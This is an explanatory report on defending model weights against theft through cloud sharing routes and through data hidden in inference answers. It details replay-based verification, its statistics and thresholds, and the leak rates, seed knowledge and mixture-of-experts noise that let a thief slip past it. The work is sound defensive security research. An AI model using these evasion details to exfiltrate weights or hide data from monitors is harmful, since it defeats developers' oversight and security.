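Some developers keep weights with more than one cloud provider, which makes these rules harder to maintain. An AWS policy that confines identities to the company's own storage has no effect in Google Cloud, which needs a different product with different settings. The providers' logs also differ in format and defaults. If a partner runs the model in its own account, the developer may have no logs and must rely on the partner to detect a theft.

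If a developer's weights sit in six cloud environments and each has an independent 5% chance of a serious gap, such as a missing ban on snapshot sharing, the chance that at least one has a gap is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. A thief needs only one gap and can search for it. Storm-0501 tried to sign in as several administrators in one of its victim's tenants, but multifactor authentication stopped it. It then found an administrator account without multifactor authentication in another tenant.

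Partners also need exceptions to the ban, and each exception is a destination that a thief can use. AWS advises naming the partner's account in the policy as well as its storage. If the policy names only the storage and the partner deletes it, someone else can create storage with the same name and receive the uploads. Each partner's account remains a risk, because the developer's own detectors cannot detect an intruder inside it.

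Copies of weights between two providers are easier to detect than copies between accounts at the same provider. They have to leave one provider's network, so a developer can route them through a metered link and check each one against its register of approved copies. For copies between accounts at the same provider, a developer can reduce the risk by keeping all its weights with that provider under one organisation and one set of bans.

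A developer can test all of this more easily than it can test a learned detector. It can open its own outside account with each provider and try to move a dummy file there by each route in the earlier table. With six environments and five routes, that is 30 attempts. The developer can record whether each attempt succeeds and whether it raises an alarm, so a single round can reveal every gap in the routes it covers. Repeating the tests after each major change in a provider's products or the developer's set-up would catch new gaps. The tests don't cover routes that the developer hasn't thought of, and providers keep adding services that can copy or share data.

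## Can weights hidden in a model's own answers be detected?

A developer can refuse to share snapshots, but its business depends on answering users. An intruder who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to their own accounts. As earlier sections explained, byte counts and perplexity filters can miss this, and an egress cap only slows it.

Rinberg and colleagues proposed a different check in November 2025. The developer reruns a sample of requests on a machine the intruder does not control, using the same randomness, and compares the results with the answers users received. The developer doesn't need to know what stolen data looks like, because the rerun shows what each answer should have been.

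### Replaying an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server then draws one at random. The randomness comes from a seed, a number that a computer expands into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have sent.

Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 60% and "grey" a probability of 40%. The server takes the next number in the sequence, which lies between 0 and 1, and sends "blue" if it is below 0.6. If the number is 0.25, the prescribed token is "blue". A perplexity filter would accept "grey" because it is a plausible word there, but the replay shows that it is the wrong one. Many serving programs draw tokens slightly differently, but the principle is the same.

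In the proposed system, the machine that passes messages between users and inference servers records every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated verification server picks some of these records at random and recomputes the prescribed tokens with a trusted copy of the model. The security team investigates large discrepancies.

The verifier reads the recorded answer and checks each token given the tokens before it. If it wrote a new answer instead, the two texts would diverge after one differing token, and comparing them would be meaningless. A single pass covers every position, so checking an answer is typically three to five times faster than writing it.

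Sampling reduces the computation much further. At 2 kilobytes per answer, a thief needs at least 500 million answers to send out a terabyte. A verifier that replays one answer in 10,000 would replay about 50,000 of them, the first after an average of 20 megabytes had left. If the thief alters only 1% of answers, a random sample of 460 still has a 99% chance of including an altered one. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one verification chip for every 200,000 inference chips is enough.

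But the verifier also has to recognise an altered answer when it replays one, which is harder because honest answers don't replay perfectly either.

### Why honest replays differ

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A model's probabilities therefore vary slightly with the order in which the chip adds thousands of numbers, which depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the server is handling. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, add more variation because the choice of parts can depend on other users' requests.

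In the example above, the replay might give "blue" a probability of 59.98% instead of 60%. This matters only if the random number falls between those two values, say at 0.5999. An honest server would then have sent "blue", but the verifier's replay would produce "grey".

Such mismatches are uncommon. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of replay as a way to check that companies run models correctly, and more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where a token differed, there were usually only two or three plausible candidates. The noise grew when the correctly run machines used two types of chip, and for one 30-billion-parameter model this made a small change in the server's settings harder to detect.

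A developer could remove most of the noise with software that always adds numbers in the same order, as long as both machines use the same hardware. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this requires about 60% more computation for inference. Otherwise, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, which a thief can exploit.

### How much room is left

Rinberg and colleagues did not stage any thefts. They calculated the most that any thief could hide in answers that pass the check. At each position, they counted the tokens that the verifier would accept, k. A position with k acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂ k bits of hidden data, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. The share of the channel that remains usable is

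share left = (average of log₂ k) ÷ log₂ V

where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 150,000, log₂ V is about 17 bits. If the verifier accepted two tokens at 2% of positions and one everywhere else, the average would be 0.02 bits and the share left would be about 0.12%.

The tests used four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and 500 prompts from real chatbot users. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the channel remained usable for hidden data. A service that sends 1 terabyte of answers a day would then leak at most 5 gigabytes a day, so stealing a 1-terabyte model would be a slow theft, taking over 200 days instead of about one.

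In Brown and colleagues' example of a text service, cutting the share of each answer that a thief could use from 10% to 0.5% would lengthen the theft from 188 days to about 3,750 and lower the chance of finishing undetected from 83% to 2%. However, Rinberg and colleagues tested the replay only on text, not on images or speech.

The theft takes less than 200 days if the service is busier or the file is smaller. At 4 terabytes of answers a day, it takes 50 days, or two weeks if the thief also compresses the weights by a factor of 3.5. In a single-author preprint, *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) found that the defence slowed theft by a factor of 146 to 254 on ordinary prompts but only 60 to 118 when the attacker chose the prompts.

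However, the calculation assumes the thief has every advantage, including exact knowledge of the model's probabilities outside the data centre, so a real thief would probably get less out.

### A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000

The abstract of the November 2025 paper gives a false-alarm rate below 0.01%, which is the share of harmless tokens that the verifier puts in the worst of three classes, "dangerous". The rate leaves out tokens in the middle class, "suspicious", which could make up nearly 0.5% of the total. The test covered at most 250,000 tokens, so the rate is based on 25 flagged tokens or fewer.

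A token is a very small unit, and a developer has to monitor billions of them. The table shows what two per-token false-alarm rates mean for 300-token answers, assuming that false alarms are independent.

| Harmless text examined | Tokens | Chance of a false alarm at 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 300 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 250 answers | 75,000 | 99.9% | 53% |
| 50,000 answers (a day's sample) | 15 million | Certain, with about 1,500 alarms | Certain, with about 150 alarms |

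Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues got a result close to the second row when they tested the rule in October 2026. They used answers from four open-weight models and raised an alarm at the first dangerous token, which led to false alarms in 98% to 100% of harmless streams of 250 answers. This suggests that the published rate is about right and that the rule is useless as an alarm when run continuously.

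It also detected theft poorly. In the simpler of two staged thefts, it raised no alarm in any stream because it classed the altered tokens as suspicious rather than dangerous.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older rule because Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine scores over time, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. The original proposal also lists gentler responses, such as limiting how much a flagged user can receive or writing a suspicious answer again before sending it. Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both papers.

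### Multiplying the evidence

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built a test that combines weak evidence from many answers. Counting the answers that contain a mismatch would not work, because 41% to 87% of harmless answers had at least one, depending on the model. Harmless mismatches happen mostly where two tokens were nearly tied. Roughly 10% to 40% of tokens mismatched at the closest ties, compared with under 0.1% where one token had clearly won, so a mismatch there is much stronger evidence of tampering.

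The test sets seven margins, from zero upwards, and asks the same question about each: does this answer contain a mismatch where the winner led by at least this much? It first learns from trusted answers how often harmless answers give a "yes". It then keeps a running score for each margin, which starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

A is 1 if the answer to the question is yes and 0 if it is no. The number q is a cautiously high estimate of how often harmless answers give a yes. The number λ controls how strongly one answer can move the score. The test sets λ using only earlier answers, and sets it to zero unless the share of yeses among them has exceeded q.

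For example, suppose q is 20% and λ is 2. A yes multiplies the score by 1 + 2 × 0.8, or 2.6, and a no multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.2, or 0.6. If harmless answers give a yes 20% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6, which is exactly 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If a theft raises the share of yeses to 50%, the score typically grows by about a quarter per answer.

The test averages the seven scores and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. Ville's inequality, which also set the threshold for the running total of bytes, limits the chance that the average ever reaches 200 on harmless answers to 1 in 200. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the possibility that q is too low, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the developer runs the test.

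The number of answers needed for an alarm depends heavily on how much the theft raises the share of yeses. With q at 20% and the best choice of λ, a theft that raises the share to 50% sets off the alarm after about 24 answers, while one that raises it to 25% takes about 720. The excess over q is a sixth as large in the second case, but detection takes 30 times as many answers, much like the relation between speed and evidence in the test that adds up bytes.

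### What it caught and what it missed

The researchers staged two kinds of theft on each model and drew 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each. In the first, the compromised server did not know the seed. The test detected the theft in every stream on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

In the second, the thief knew the seed and could imitate the pattern of harmless mismatches. The table shows the share of streams the test caught at three leak rates. The figure in brackets is how many days a thief would need to send 1 terabyte at that rate, if the service sent 1 terabyte of answers a day and the thief used all of them.

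| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (2,300 days) | 46% (880 days) | 100% (450 days) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (1,600 days) | 100% (620 days) | 100% (340 days) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (1,700 days) | 0% (670 days) | 2% (340 days) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (2,400 days) | 0% (970 days) | 0% (530 days) |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which had more harmless mismatches that a thief could use to hide stolen weights. Four models are too few to show that the design caused this, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't claim that it did.

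Every leak the test missed would take about a year or longer to deliver a terabyte. This is a good result for a large model, because a thief can avoid detection only by leaking so slowly that the theft may not be worth finishing. A small or heavily compressed model is less safe. The test never caught the fastest leak from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which would deliver a 15-gigabyte file in about eight days.

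A stream of 250 answers is also short, since a verifier that replays 50,000 answers a day gets through 250 in about seven minutes. A leak that the experiment missed might therefore be caught later the same day, but only if it pushes the share of yeses above q. The experiment set q high because it estimated each rate from just 125 trusted answers. If 25 of the 125 gave a yes, the method would set q at about 33% instead of 20%, and a theft that raised the true rate to 30% would never be caught. With 12,500 trusted answers and the same proportion of yeses, q would be about 21%. Collecting more trusted answers is probably the easiest way to improve the test.

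### Why accumulation suits slow theft

With a fixed error rate per token, a false alarm becomes more likely the longer the test runs. To keep the chance of one under 1% over a year, a verifier that checks 15 million tokens a day would need an error rate of about one in 550 billion. The multiplied score keeps that chance to at most 1% however long the test runs, and every further answer adds evidence if a theft is under way. A thief who goes slowly gives the test more answers to check, though each is weaker evidence.

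This works only if harmless answers keep behaving as they did during calibration. The 1% bound assumes the same model, chips, serving software and mix of prompts. If q is 33% and a software update raises the harmless share of yeses from 20% to 40%, the score starts to climb and triggers a false alarm after about 550 answers, or a quarter of an hour at 50,000 answers a day. The developer therefore has to collect new trusted answers after every update, and if an intruder is already altering answers by then, the altered answers become part of the baseline.

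The problem is milder than it was for traffic volumes, which depend on customers. The developer decides when to change its chips and software, so it can prepare a new baseline in advance on machines that have never served the public. It has less control over the prompts, which change with every new group of users.

A developer must also decide which answers to put in one stream. A thief who uses a few accounts alters a tiny share of all answers, so the excess may be too small to notice in a single stream for the whole service. Separate streams for each server would help if the thief controls only a few servers. With 1,000 streams, the alarm threshold must rise from 200 to 200,000 to keep the same overall bound on false alarms. Because the score grows by multiplication, reaching the higher threshold takes only 2.3 times as many answers. Separate streams for each account are impractical, since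 a user who receives ten answers a day would have one replayed only about every three years.

### What the verifier depends on

The verification server holds another copy of the weights, which a thief could target instead. It needs to send out little more than a verdict on each answer, so the developer can cap its outbound traffic far more tightly than an inference server's. It also has to run code that the intruder cannot change.

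If an intruder can send one answer and log another, replaying the logged answers will not reveal the theft. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to check that the logs match what left a whole data centre. Splitters on the outgoing fibre would feed a device that computes a short fingerprint of everything that passes, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint. The device would also suppress signals that replay cannot detect, such as the timing of messages. They designed it for verifying international agreements on AI and expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months of a small engineering team's work.

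The thief must not be able to choose the seeds or predict which answers the verifier will replay. Keeping the seeds secret from the inference server seems to help even more, since in the staged thefts the thief without the seed was always caught within a few dozen answers. A developer could keep them secret by making the final random draw on a separate, isolated machine. The developer can also stop telling customers how probable each token was. Both staged thefts relied on that information, which Anthropic's interface does not provide, although a thief could smuggle out weights without it at a lower rate.

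Replay protects weights because they are large, but it gives almost no protection to small secrets. At the slowest leak rate in the table, a thief could extract a 256-bit encryption key in about 135 answers, and the test did not detect leaks at that rate within 250 answers. If the thief already has an encrypted backup of the weights, perhaps through one of the cloud routes in the previous section, they need only the key. The developer should therefore keep its backup keys off its inference servers.

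None of these results comes from a frontier model or a busy commercial service. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues presented their test in a short workshop paper, which usually gets a lighter review than a full conference paper. Their servers also handled one request at a time, which removes a major source of honest noise. Measurements by Rinberg and colleagues show roughly how much this noise can differ. When they sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, the answers branched at about 5% of points, compared with 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine. More honest noise means a higher q and more room for a thief to hide data. Many commercial services also generate text faster by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check, and some versions of this would give a thief still more room.

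A developer could measure its own noise by replaying a sample of its model's answers before it has any reason to suspect a theft. The harmless mismatches it records would give the theft detector its baseline, and the replays can also reveal faults in the service. Karvonen and colleagues point to one such fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks, in which the servers failed to pick the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
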